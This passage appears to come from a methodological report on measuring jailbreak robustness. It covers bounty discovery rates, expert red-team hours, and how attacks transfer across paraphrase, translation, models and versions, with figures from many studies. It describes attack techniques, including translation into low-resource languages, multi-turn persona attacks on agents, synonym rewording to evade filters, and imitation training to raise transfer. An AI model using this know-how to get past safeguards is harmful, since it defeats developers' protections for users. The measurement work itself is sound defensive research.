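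The rules also changed between campaigns. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their marking lists, and stopped deducting attempts from their credits. These changes should have helped the attackers. But Anthropic also raised the top prize from $25,000 to $35,000 and cut the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions, which gave people less reason to submit an attack that worked on only six. Together, the changes could have raised or lowered the count.

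### Who counts as a red-teamer

Some people may have joined the bounty programme to get free use of the model, and their ordinary queries would make the discovery rate look lower. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count only queries from users for whom the classifier refused more than 5% of queries.

This filter removes many irrelevant queries, but it makes the denominator depend on the classifier under test. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, which pushes more users over the 5% line and adds their queries to the total. Its discovery rate then falls even if it stops no more attacks. The filter can also exclude careful attackers whose messages rarely trigger a refusal, the kind developers should worry about most. A registration form or manual review of each user's activity would identify red-teamers without relying on the classifier's decisions.

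### Mean and minimum discovery times

The same campaigns can also be measured by the hours each finder spent. One of the two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier was universal, and its finder reported 100 hours of work. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage design took an average of 33 hours each, and none produced answers to all eight questions. The one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours and wasn't universal either.

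Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system's minimum discovery time, 30 hours, is the highest of the four designs. But the system had only one discovery, so its mean is also 30 hours, which is lower than the two-stage design's mean of 33.

The minimum also depends heavily on how many people take part. If each person needs 1,000 hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour, the fastest of 10 people will succeed after about 100 hours and the fastest of 100 after about 10 hours. Because discovery times depend on the volume of red teaming, Cunningham and colleagues use the rate per query as their main measure.

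Finders' hours also leave out the time spent by everyone who failed. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability, whose finder reported 30 hours of work. The total is almost 60 times the finder's figure, though the two aren't exactly comparable because the total comes from logs divided into five-minute blocks and the 30 hours are self-reported. One discovery in 1,736 hours is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 310 hours to tens of thousands of hours per vulnerability. The top prize of $35,000, spread over all the participants' hours, would be about $20 an hour, which may not be enough to keep the best attackers interested.

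### Experts outside the bounty

The choice of attackers affected the result. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the programme did, with "substantial effort and automated tools". Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many experts took part or how many hours they spent.

The 569,000 bounty queries are informative about the kind of people who joined and the methods they used, but they can't put a limit on what a better-equipped expert would need, just as FAR.AI's random sample couldn't put a limit on other kinds of search. The same caution applies to the absence of universal jailbreaks against the production system, because that result also comes from the bounty. A developer worried about well-funded attackers should give more weight to a single success by outside experts than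 to hundreds of thousands of failed bounty queries.

### When AI does part of the work

Participants in the production campaign sent about 114 queries per logged hour, nearly two a minute, so they probably used scripts for many of them. An "expert hour" already included some automation, and AI agents can now do much more of the work.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system in which an operator states goals in ordinary language and an AI agent builds and runs the attacks. In one case study, the agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, without anyone writing code. It mainly saved the time people spend connecting existing attack tools. The target was Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, so the result is weak evidence about how fast an agent could invent a new attack on a heavily guarded system.

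Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the $330 attack described earlier, is stronger evidence. AISI introduced it in February 2026 as an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It used 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as the whole production bounty received. One jailbreak in 660,000 queries is 0.0015 per thousand, lower than the measured rate for any of Anthropic's four designs. A rate per query can therefore make a system look very secure even when queries cost the attacker almost nothing.

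Red teaming still needs human experts despite automation. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak from that search and the safeguards active, the model solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and OpenAI's fixes then cut that to zero. AISI's experts kept finding jailbreaks that worked on long tasks, often within hours. The comparison is loose because OpenAI doesn't report how much time its engineers spent on the search or how much automation AISI used.

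Better tools also make expert times from different years hard to compare. Suppose an expert takes six hours to find a universal jailbreak for one year's system and six hours for the next year's, but new tools have made the expert three times as fast. The second system would have taken 18 hours with the old tools, so its safeguards have improved, even though an attacker with the new tools still needs only six hours.

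A tester can separate the two effects by keeping an old system with its safeguards and having comparable experts attack it again with current tools. If the attack now takes two hours instead of six, the tools account for a threefold speed-up. The experts must not already know the old system's weaknesses, because that knowledge would also shorten the attack. The report should also list the models and computation the experts used, and the hours they spent building tools before timing began.

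## Whether an attack survives paraphrase and translation

The hours an expert spends finding a jailbreak pay off for longer if it still works after the attacker rewords or translates it. The transfer rate measures how well exploits survive a change like this:

transfer rate = exploits that work in both settings ÷ exploits that work in the original setting

An attack's survival rate under paraphrase or translation is the conditional probability that it works in the new setting given that it works in the original one. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) uses the same definition for prompt injections moved from one model to another.

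The transfer rate depends on which language's successful attacks are used as the denominator. Suppose a tester tries 200 attacks in English and 100 work. After translation, 40 of those 100 still work, and so do 20 of the attacks that failed in English. The transfer rate from English to the new language is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%, while the attack success rate in the new language is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. The transfer rate from the new language to English is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%.

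### Measuring a transfer rate

The tester first reruns every exploit in its original form. Some will have succeeded by luck, and the judge will have wrongly marked others as successes. Both kinds would later look like exploits that failed to transfer. An exploit that works on half of its runs will fail half the time in translation even if the translation changes nothing. The original and each variant therefore need to be run several times, with the same number of runs for each.

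A good variant of an attack prompt keeps its meaning but differs clearly in wording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) made paraphrases by machine-translating English requests into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. They kept only paraphrases whose text similarity to the original was between 0.30 and 0.88, where 1 means identical. A model then rated 92% of the paraphrases and 94% of Chinese translations as keeping the original's harmful intent, but only 82% of versions recast as indirect or hypothetical questions. Some of these recast versions had become abstract questions that a model could answer harmlessly.

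Automatic similarity scores are an easier way to check that a rewording keeps the original meaning. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reworded the persona descriptions in its system prompts. It kept the length within 10% of the original and required a score of at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares texts by the meanings of their words in context. Such a score can stay high when a single changed word reverses the meaning, so a person should read at least a sample, and for translations that person has to know both languages.

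### How much credit the attack deserves

The tester also needs to send the same harmful requests in the translated language without the attack. Suppose 40 of 100 English exploits succeed after translation, and 15 of the 100 plain requests succeed too. The transfer rate is 40%, but the attack raises the success rate by only 25 percentage points.

The number of goals that the attack made reachable depends on how many of its successes the plain requests also reached. If the attack's 40 successes include all 15 goals that the plain requests reached, it made 25 goals reachable. If they include none of the 15, it made 40 goals reachable but failed on 15 that the plain requests reached. The net gain is 25 points either way, but the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 33 points with full overlap and from 11 to 39 with none. A report should therefore give the overlap as well as the two totals. The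 15 plain successes are also evidence of a weakness, but in the model's safeguards for that language.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, published the figures needed for this subtraction. They sent 200 HarmBench requests to six models in ten languages, with and without two jailbreaks. One of the jailbreaks combines rules against refusing with an added string of characters, and its designers had tuned it on GPT-4o:

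| Model and language | Plain request | With jailbreak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 6.0% | 94.5% | +88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu | 50.0% | 60.0% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o, English | 4.0% | 15.0% | +11.0 |
| GPT-4o, Bengali | 8.0% | 82.0% | +74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, English | 6.0% | 0.0% | −6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Swahili | 6.0% | 47.5% | +41.5 |

Transfer rates can't replace testing from scratch in each language. On Llama, the jailbreak has a 60% success rate in Telugu, but half of the requests succeed there without it, so that rate is weak evidence that the jailbreak survives translation. On Claude Sonnet 4, the jailbreak never worked in English, so a tester who translated only successful English attacks would have missed the weakness in Swahili.

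The other jailbreak rewrites requests as logical formulas. Averaged over the models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for these formulas. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests but the safest under both jailbreaks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow complicated tricks better in languages they know well. The figures support this only weakly, because they don't separate refusals from unusable answers. The HarmBench rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with dividing by all 200 requests, so a nonsensical answer probably lowered the rate just as a refusal did.

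### Exact wording and underlying technique

Some attacks depend on an exact string, such as the characters GCG computes, which mean nothing to a human reader and don't survive a paraphrase. Others depend on an idea, such as a false pretext, that an attacker can express in many ways. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a defence in which a second model paraphrases each prompt before the target model receives it. This should break up meaningless strings but leave ordinary instructions intact, including malicious ones.

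A tester should say what the paraphrase changed. If it changes the wording but keeps the technique, the result measures whether the technique transfers. *GitInject* (2026) tested this kind of paraphrase on prompt injections against AI coding assistants that run automatically on software repositories. It tried two injections, each in a configuration file and in the description of a proposed code change. Both worked in the file and failed in the description. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote ten paraphrases of each injection for each location, varying the phrasing, the order of sections and the harmless text around the injection. All 20 paraphrases in the file succeeded, and all 20 in the description failed.

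In this test, the attack's success depended on location rather than wording. All ten paraphrases succeeded, but each ran only once, on one model, and that result is compatible with a true transfer rate as low as 74%.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reached a similar result with an injected claim aimed at agents that make purchases. It tested 16 framings of the same sentence across 15 product categories. The attack survived paraphrase on most models but not all, and the paper attributes the difference between models to how developers trained each one to treat such claims.

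Other attacks are more sensitive to wording. Atil and colleagues replaced the names in their logical formulas with synonyms, which kept the logic the same but changed success rates a lot in most cases. Logical form alone therefore doesn't explain why that jailbreak works.

### Rewording plain requests

Zhou and colleagues tested paraphrase without any jailbreak. They used five versions of each of 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. They ran every version on five models at temperature 0.

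No version was the most dangerous on every model. Of the 20 comparisons between a reworded version and the original, six showed a statistically significant difference, and most of those made the model safer. But different requests succeeded in different versions, so the share that succeeded in at least one was always higher than the share for any single version:

| Model | Original wording | Worst single version | Any of the five |
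|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Testing five versions of an attack gives a model five chances to fail, so Zhou and colleagues also sent the original wording five times to two of the models. The repeats produced no new successes, which is good evidence that the wording caused the extra successes on those two models. At the higher temperatures of ordinary use, repetition alone would add successes.

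The study doesn't report transfer rates, but we can calculate a few from its counts. On GPT-4o-mini, 28 requests succeeded in English, and 26 of them also succeeded in Chinese, a transfer rate of 93%. Another 24 succeeded only in Chinese. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55 requests succeeded in the original wording but only 24 in the mixture of Chinese and English, so the transfer rate was at most 44%.

Rewording also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. For 6% to 18% of the harmless prompts a model had answered in the original wording, it refused at least one other version. Much of the effect may therefore be general sensitivity to wording rather than a specific failure of safety training.

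### What fragile wording tells a defender

An exploit that fails after almost any rewording probably depends on its exact phrasing, and blocking that text may be enough. If the exploit survives most rewordings, the developer has to address the underlying technique. *PatchBench* (2026) tests fixes in the same way, using paraphrases and translations of the original failure.

A low transfer rate offers little protection when an attacker can cheaply try many paraphrases. If each paraphrase of a blocked exploit has an independent 5% chance of working, 59 paraphrases give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. At $0.05 per query, trying all 59 costs about $3.

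The chances usually aren't independent, though. If they had been in the study by Zhou and colleagues, between 26% and 58% of requests would have succeeded in at least one of the five versions, depending on the model, but only 12% to 28% did. In the *GitInject* test, an injection that failed in one wording failed in all of them. An average of 5% can mean that one exploit in 20 survives any rewording and the other 19 survive none. A tester can check for this by writing many paraphrases of each exploit and reporting the share of exploits with at least one that works.

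Rewording a jailbreak to evade a filter can also weaken it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares incoming prompts with known jailbreaks before making further checks. Of 1,440 jailbreak prompts, 4.9% got past the whole defence and succeeded. GPT-4o-mini then replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds to make each prompt less similar to the known ones. This got 232 prompts past the comparison, but only 20, or 1.4% of the total, still worked as jailbreaks. The rewording was optimised only to reduce similarity, so an attacker who also checked after each round that the jailbreak still worked would probably do better.

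A filter built from well-known English jailbreaks can also catch their translations, but it may miss new attacks in any language. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova and Minko, 2026) tested a filter that compares prompts in four languages with a fixed list of English jailbreaks. The filter's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, and guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was as high as 0.99 for standard jailbreak templates but only 0.60 to 0.70 for more varied harmful prompts.

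### Translation as a jailbreak

In 2023, translation alone could defeat GPT-4's safeguards. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages and GPT-4's answers back into English. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, all low-resource languages, for which little training text exists.

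The 79% figure counts a request as successful if it worked in any of those four languages. Having four attempts per request explains little of the gap, because four widely used languages, counted the same way, reached only 11%.

Human annotators labelled the answers and separated unclear ones from refusals. About two thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it. It also sometimes misread the request, for example by interpreting a hacking "script" as a play. The low success rates in those two languages may therefore reflect poor comprehension more than good safeguards.

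A weaker judge would have counted many of those answers as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tried the same four languages on three open models. Searching for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while using a model to score how specific and convincing each answer was gave 2.7%. Of 50 answers checked from one of the open models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

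Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why translation had a much smaller effect in their study than in those of 2023: newer models handle translated requests more safely, and the older studies didn't check that the translations kept the harmful intent. Both are plausible, but Chinese has abundant training text, so the comparison is weak evidence about Zulu or Hmong.

### Telling poor comprehension from safety

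*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven African languages, including Hausa, Yorùbá and Amharic. Two translators per language corrected the machine translations. The judge labelled each answer jailbroken, refused or deflected. Deflected answers neither helped nor refused, usually because the model seemed not to understand. Each pair of figures in the table gives English first, then the African languages. The last column, which isn't from the paper, leaves out deflected answers.

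| Model | Jailbroken | Deflected | Jailbroken, without deflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% / 38.1% | 3.8% / 44.1% | 41% / 68% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% / 23.5% | 4.5% / 15.8% | 17% / 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% / 9.3% | 3.5% / 7.6% | 6% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% / 32.6% | 5.0% / 24% | 15% / 43% |
| Grok 4 | 23.1% / 9.0% | 4.8% / 12.3% | 24% / 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% / 2.4% | 21.9% / 44.0% | 3% / 4% |

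The attack success rate against GPT-3.5 was about the same in both settings, but its refusals fell from 56% to 18%, mostly replaced by confused replies. If a later version understood these languages better without learning to refuse in them, attacks would succeed much more often. The last column is only a rough guide to that risk, because models sometimes deflect requests they understand. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the requests in English.

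Grok 4, by contrast, was safer in the African languages, so an unusual language does not consistently weaken safeguards, even among recent models. Akinode and colleagues also had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers and found that the judge agreed with them less often in lower-resource languages and less widely supported scripts.

A judge can also undercount successes outside English. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* tested its injection in ten languages and found an overall success rate of 81.1%, with 80.6% in English, 100% in German and 44.4% in Russian. Its automatic judge, which relies on an English word list, differed from a panel of independent judges on 52 of 2,391 answers and undercounted successes in 51 of those. This undercounting may account for some of the apparent resistance in Russian.

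Mistranslation can hide a weakness as well. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that single translated requests didn't work on five commercial chatbots but that longer conversations did. When native speakers replaced automated translation, the average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. The paper concludes that translation quality decides whether such jailbreaks succeed. That may be too strong, because native speakers can also improvise better than a script can. The gain was largest in Afrikaans, at 20 points, even though machine translation was probably already good there because Afrikaans is close to English.

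### Agents in seven languages

*Helpful to a Fault* has the best controls for these problems. It tests tool-using agents with an automated attacker called STING. One model invents an innocent-looking persona and splits a harmful task into phases. A second model plays the persona and talks the target through the phases. Two judges read each reply, one to detect refusals and the other to decide whether the target has completed the current phase. The attacker uses their feedback to decide whether to try again or move on. The attack succeeds when the target has completed every phase.

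The 176 tasks come from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, and cover 44 harmful behaviours in four wordings each. STING tries up to ten strategies per task, with up to ten turns per strategy. The languages are English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. The attacker writes a new conversation in each language from the same English plans, so the experiment tests the technique rather than the exact wording.

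In English, STING raised the average AgentHarm score, which measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, from 16.0 to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 24.3 to 34.1 for GPT-5.1. But the baseline is one plain prompt, while STING's score is the best of up to ten strategies, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries.

The study measures time to first jailbreak in strategies. Its discovery curve, Dis(s), is the share of tasks that the attacker has completed within s strategies, which is the same as ASR@N with a strategy as the attempt. It sums up the curve as restricted mean jailbreak discovery, or RMJD:

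RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(K)

K is the maximum number of strategies. If the curve is 20%, 50% and 60% after one, two and three strategies, RMJD is 1.3. If it is 50%, 60% and 60%, the final rate is the same but RMJD is 1.7, because the jailbreaks came sooner. Average total attempts equals K + Dis(K) − RMJD.

The study compares languages by estimating a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. A ratio of 0.5 for Telugu would mean that this chance is half as high as in English for the same harmful task. Comparing within each task keeps differences in task difficulty from distorting the result.

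| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Chinese | 85.2% | 46.6% | 60.2% |
| French | 89.2% | 50.6% | 64.2% |
| Ukrainian | 84.7% | 50.6% | 65.9% |
| Hindi | 83.0% | 52.8% | 65.3% |
| Urdu | 88.6% | 46.6% | 68.8% |
| Telugu | 80.1% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
| Any of the seven | 98.9% | 77.3% | 81.8% |

These success rates don't rise steadily as languages become rarer, unlike those of GPT-4 in 2023. Five of the 18 hazard ratios had a 95% interval that excluded 1, the value for no difference. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English. Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. The study's conclusion that language has a limited effect is fair, although English had the lowest success rate on two of the three models.

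Poor comprehension doesn't seem to explain the result. On harmless tasks, the three agents scored between 70 and 79 in every language. People checked samples of the judges' decisions in all seven languages, and the judges were right about at least 98% of the refusals and completed phases they had flagged. When STING wrote its plans in French, Hindi or Telugu instead of English, scores on the two models tested changed by at most 2.2 points.

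Qwen3-Next's apparent safety in Telugu is misleading. Its AgentHarm score was slightly higher in Telugu than in English (74.1 against 72.6), so it was at least as likely to attempt harmful tasks, but it often used its tools imperfectly and produced output that didn't achieve the attacker's goal.

The increase from 44% to 77% on GPT-5.1 in the last row of the table may come from extra attempts as well as from switching languages, because using seven languages also means seven times as many conversations. Separating the two effects would require a control that runs the English attack seven times, as Zhou and colleagues did with repeated prompts.

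A separate filter's effectiveness can vary more across languages than the model's own refusals do. On Qwen3-Next, a system prompt instruction to refuse harmful plans cut the AgentHarm score by 33% to 41% in all seven languages. OpenAI's moderation filter cut it by 12.5% in English and 17.2% in French, but by only 2.4% in Telugu.

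## Whether an attack carries over to other models, versions and configurations

Rewording or translating an exploit changes only the attack, but the target system can also change. An attacker may try the exploit on another company's model, a developer may release a new version, or a customer may run the same model with different settings. The transfer rate applies to each of these changes in the same way.

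### The transfer matrix

When testers compare several systems, each ordered pair has its own transfer rate. A transfer matrix shows these rates, with a row for each system on which testers found exploits and a column for each system on which they replayed them. Suppose a tester tries the same 1,000 attacks on two hypothetical systems, Cedar and Elm. Of these attacks, 400 work on Cedar, 20 work on Elm, and 16 work on both.

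| Found on | Replayed on Cedar | Replayed on Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar (400 exploits) | 100% | 4% |
| Elm (20 exploits) | 80% | 100% |

The 80% and the 4% count the same 16 attacks. They differ because 16 is most of Elm's exploits but very few of Cedar's.

A weak target also inflates every rate in its column. Any 20 attacks picked at random from the list would succeed about 40% of the time on Cedar, so the 80% overstates what is special about Elm's exploits. Dividing by the target's overall success rate corrects for this:

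lift = transfer rate ÷ success rate of all attacks on the target

The lift is 2 in both directions (80% ÷ 40% from Elm to Cedar, and 4% ÷ 2% from Cedar to Elm), so an exploit found on one system is twice as likely as an average attack to work on the other. To calculate lift, the tester has to replay the attacks that failed on the first system as well as those that worked.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a transfer matrix based on attacks from a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply did not reveal this to the user. The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models.

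Transfer between models was very asymmetric. The 44 attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44–81% of the time on the others. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, worked 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry among open models, where attacks developed on stronger models often worked on smaller ones.

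Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to beat strong safety training, and that many models share such weaknesses. That is plausible, but the mix of scenarios could explain some of the pattern. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the competition's 37 main scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. If those 13 were easier for attackers on every model, the exploits that worked on Opus 4.5 would transfer well for that reason alone. Comparing exploits within the same scenarios would separate the two explanations. Participants could also adapt a strategy that had worked on one model to another, so the model in the row isn't always the one they developed the attack on.

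Average success rates across all the replayed attacks ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. These averages depend on which attacks are in the set. Most of the attacks came from the less robust models, and each model's average includes the attacks that first succeeded against it. Of the 44 attacks that first succeeded against Opus 4.5, at least half worked again when replayed on it. Those repeat successes make up about a third or more of its roughly 67 failures.

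Those reruns form the diagonal of the matrix, and their success rate was well below 100%. As with translated exploits, some failures on other models therefore come from unreliable exploits and not from the change of model.

### Models trained in the same way

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether jailbreaks exploit only a model's training data and safety training, in which case models with the same training would fall to the same attacks. The study used three base models with 1 billion parameters, which had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse. They were pretrained separately on the same data with different random seeds. Chang and colleagues made four safety-trained versions of each, changing only the order of the training examples, for a total of 12 models. Every model answered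 each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

151 prompts (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on all 12 models, and another 215 (6.7%) worked at most 10% of the time on every model. The remaining 89% include prompts that worked about half the time on every model, so these counts alone don't measure how much success rates varied between models.

A larger experiment measured the disagreement directly in 150 models. It used 25 sets of pretraining data, three base models per set, and two rounds of safety training per base model. The carry-over rate is the transfer rate for prompts that work at least nine times in ten.

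| What two models share | Carry-over rate | Correlation of success rates across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 75.0% | 0.984 |
| Only the pretraining data | 60.9% | 0.811 |
| Neither | 58.7% | 0.779 |

Sharing a base model mattered much more than sharing data. Much of the loss in transfer between models with the same base comes from prompts near the 90% cut-off for reliability, which can work 18 times out of 20 on one model and 17 on another. Only one of 240,825 comparisons between these models found a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one and at most 10% on the other. The published figures imply that about 22% of prompts were reliable on a typical model. Even between models that shared neither base nor data, a prompt that was reliable on one was therefore about 2.7 times as likely as the average prompt to be reliable on the other, though all the models had the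 same architecture and safety training data.

The most effective attack also changed between model versions. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the best one stayed the same in 67% of pairs separated by a new round of safety training, but in only 27% of pairs separated by a new pretraining run. A red team's ranking of attacks on one model may therefore partly reflect chance effects of a single training run.

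These models are very small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for frontier models. The automated judge also counted many refusals as successes. A human audit corrected the average success rate from 53% to 28%, so the share of prompts that work on every model is probably below 4.7%. The main result doesn't seem to depend on the judge, since human labels for four of the models also showed closer agreement when two models shared a base.

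### What predicts transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for measurable properties that predict whether a jailbreak will transfer. They tested 20 open models on 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its average score on the source model, and counted it as a success on the target model if at least one answer scored 0.5 or more.

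They also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. In each model, they paired each of 10,000 harmless prompts with the 100 others that produced the most similar internal activity. The similarity of two models is the number of pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one.

A prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. This was measured by the AUC, which here is the chance that a prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than one that doesn't. Predictions were never poor when the two models were highly similar, but ranged from poor to good for less similar models. A weak target inflates the success rates in its column of a transfer matrix, but doesn't by itself raise the AUC. However, the AUC doesn't measure how often attacks transfer.

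To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In all three pairs they tried, the models became more similar, and jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated. An attacker could prepare this way without sending the target any harmful requests, so a budget that counts only attack queries would not include the preparation.

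An experiment by Chang and colleagues gives the explanation some support. They took pairs of models from different pretraining runs and, for each prompt, changed how strongly one model's internal activity pointed in a direction linked to refusal. Matching this value to the other model's raised the pair's agreement about halfway to that of models with the same base. Two models may therefore be vulnerable to different jailbreaks largely because they differ in which prompts trigger refusal. The experiment covered only one set of pretraining data.

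### Old attacks on new versions

A company's new model can have the same weakness as its predecessor. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request sent without a jailbreak. FAR.AI then tried a jailbreak that had been written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked unmodified on 100% of the requests, after about 15 minutes of effort. Because DeepSeek releases its weights, it can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

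One surviving exploit proves that a weakness remains, but it is weak evidence of the transfer rate from V3.2 to V4-Pro. Replaying a whole catalogue is more informative. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) does this with the catalogue of 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks. It reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, to which Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the number of tries per jailbreak, so the counts show a trend but can't be converted to success rates.

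In the JailMeter study, Huang and colleagues applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on 12 Llama and GPT models. Success rates generally fell with newer models, which they attribute to better safety training. But they had prepared the prompts using two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-4o-mini. The results therefore show that old attacks work less well on newer models, but not that an attacker who developed attacks against the newest model would fail. Attacks also had low success rates on some small models because those models couldn't follow complicated jailbreak instructions.

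### Whether a new search is harder

If an old exploit still works on a new release, it sets an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, such as FAR.AI's 15 minutes. The exploit's failure wouldn't establish a minimum, because a replacement may be just as easy to find. Replaying old attacks and searching for new ones can therefore give opposite impressions of the same release.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed against version 1 of a system. The developer trains version 2 on those 20 exploits, and a red team then tries 1,000 new attacks on it.

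| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1's exploits that work | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| New attacks that work | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Average attempts per new exploit | 50 | 50 |

The success rate of the old exploits has fallen by 95%, but the effort needed to find a new one hasn't changed. Comparing new searches takes a lot of data. With 20 successes on each version, the true success rate on version 2 could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the rate on version 1.

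Old attacks can also stop working without any targeted fix. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, 39% of the prompts that worked reliably on one model did not work reliably on another model trained on the same data in a separate run. They counted every pair of models in both directions, so the second model was no safer on average than the first. If a tester chooses exploits because they work on the old version, the new version will tend to look safer even when it is only different.

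*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study of Fable 5 described earlier, reports results from new searches and also covers Opus 4.8 and the later Fable 5.1. Franco ran two attacks on all three models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. One was the tree search TAP, and the other rewrites a request once in a persuasive form without using the target's answers. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

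| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasive rewriting, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the number of old jailbreaks that worked in 0DIN's tests fell by 88%, from 91 to 11, though the final drop may be smaller because access was suspended. In the other study, the success rate of new tree searches fell by 41%, but it barely changed among attempts that received an answer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different attacks and judges, but it suggests that replaying old attacks overstated the improvement.

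Franco attributes most of the difference in tree-search results between these two models to Fable 5 returning empty responses more often. An attacker gains nothing from an empty response, so the 41% better measures how much harder the search became. The rate among answered attempts is still useful to developers because it suggests that Fable 5's protection came largely from not answering.

Both attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, and the increase was especially large for persuasive rewriting. Part of the increase may come from the attacking model, since Franco used a newer one against Fable 5.1 and hasn't rerun the Fable 5 tests with it. But a stronger attacker can't easily explain why the tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judges must agree.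 Opus 4.8 is the least robust model if one or two are enough, while Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold.

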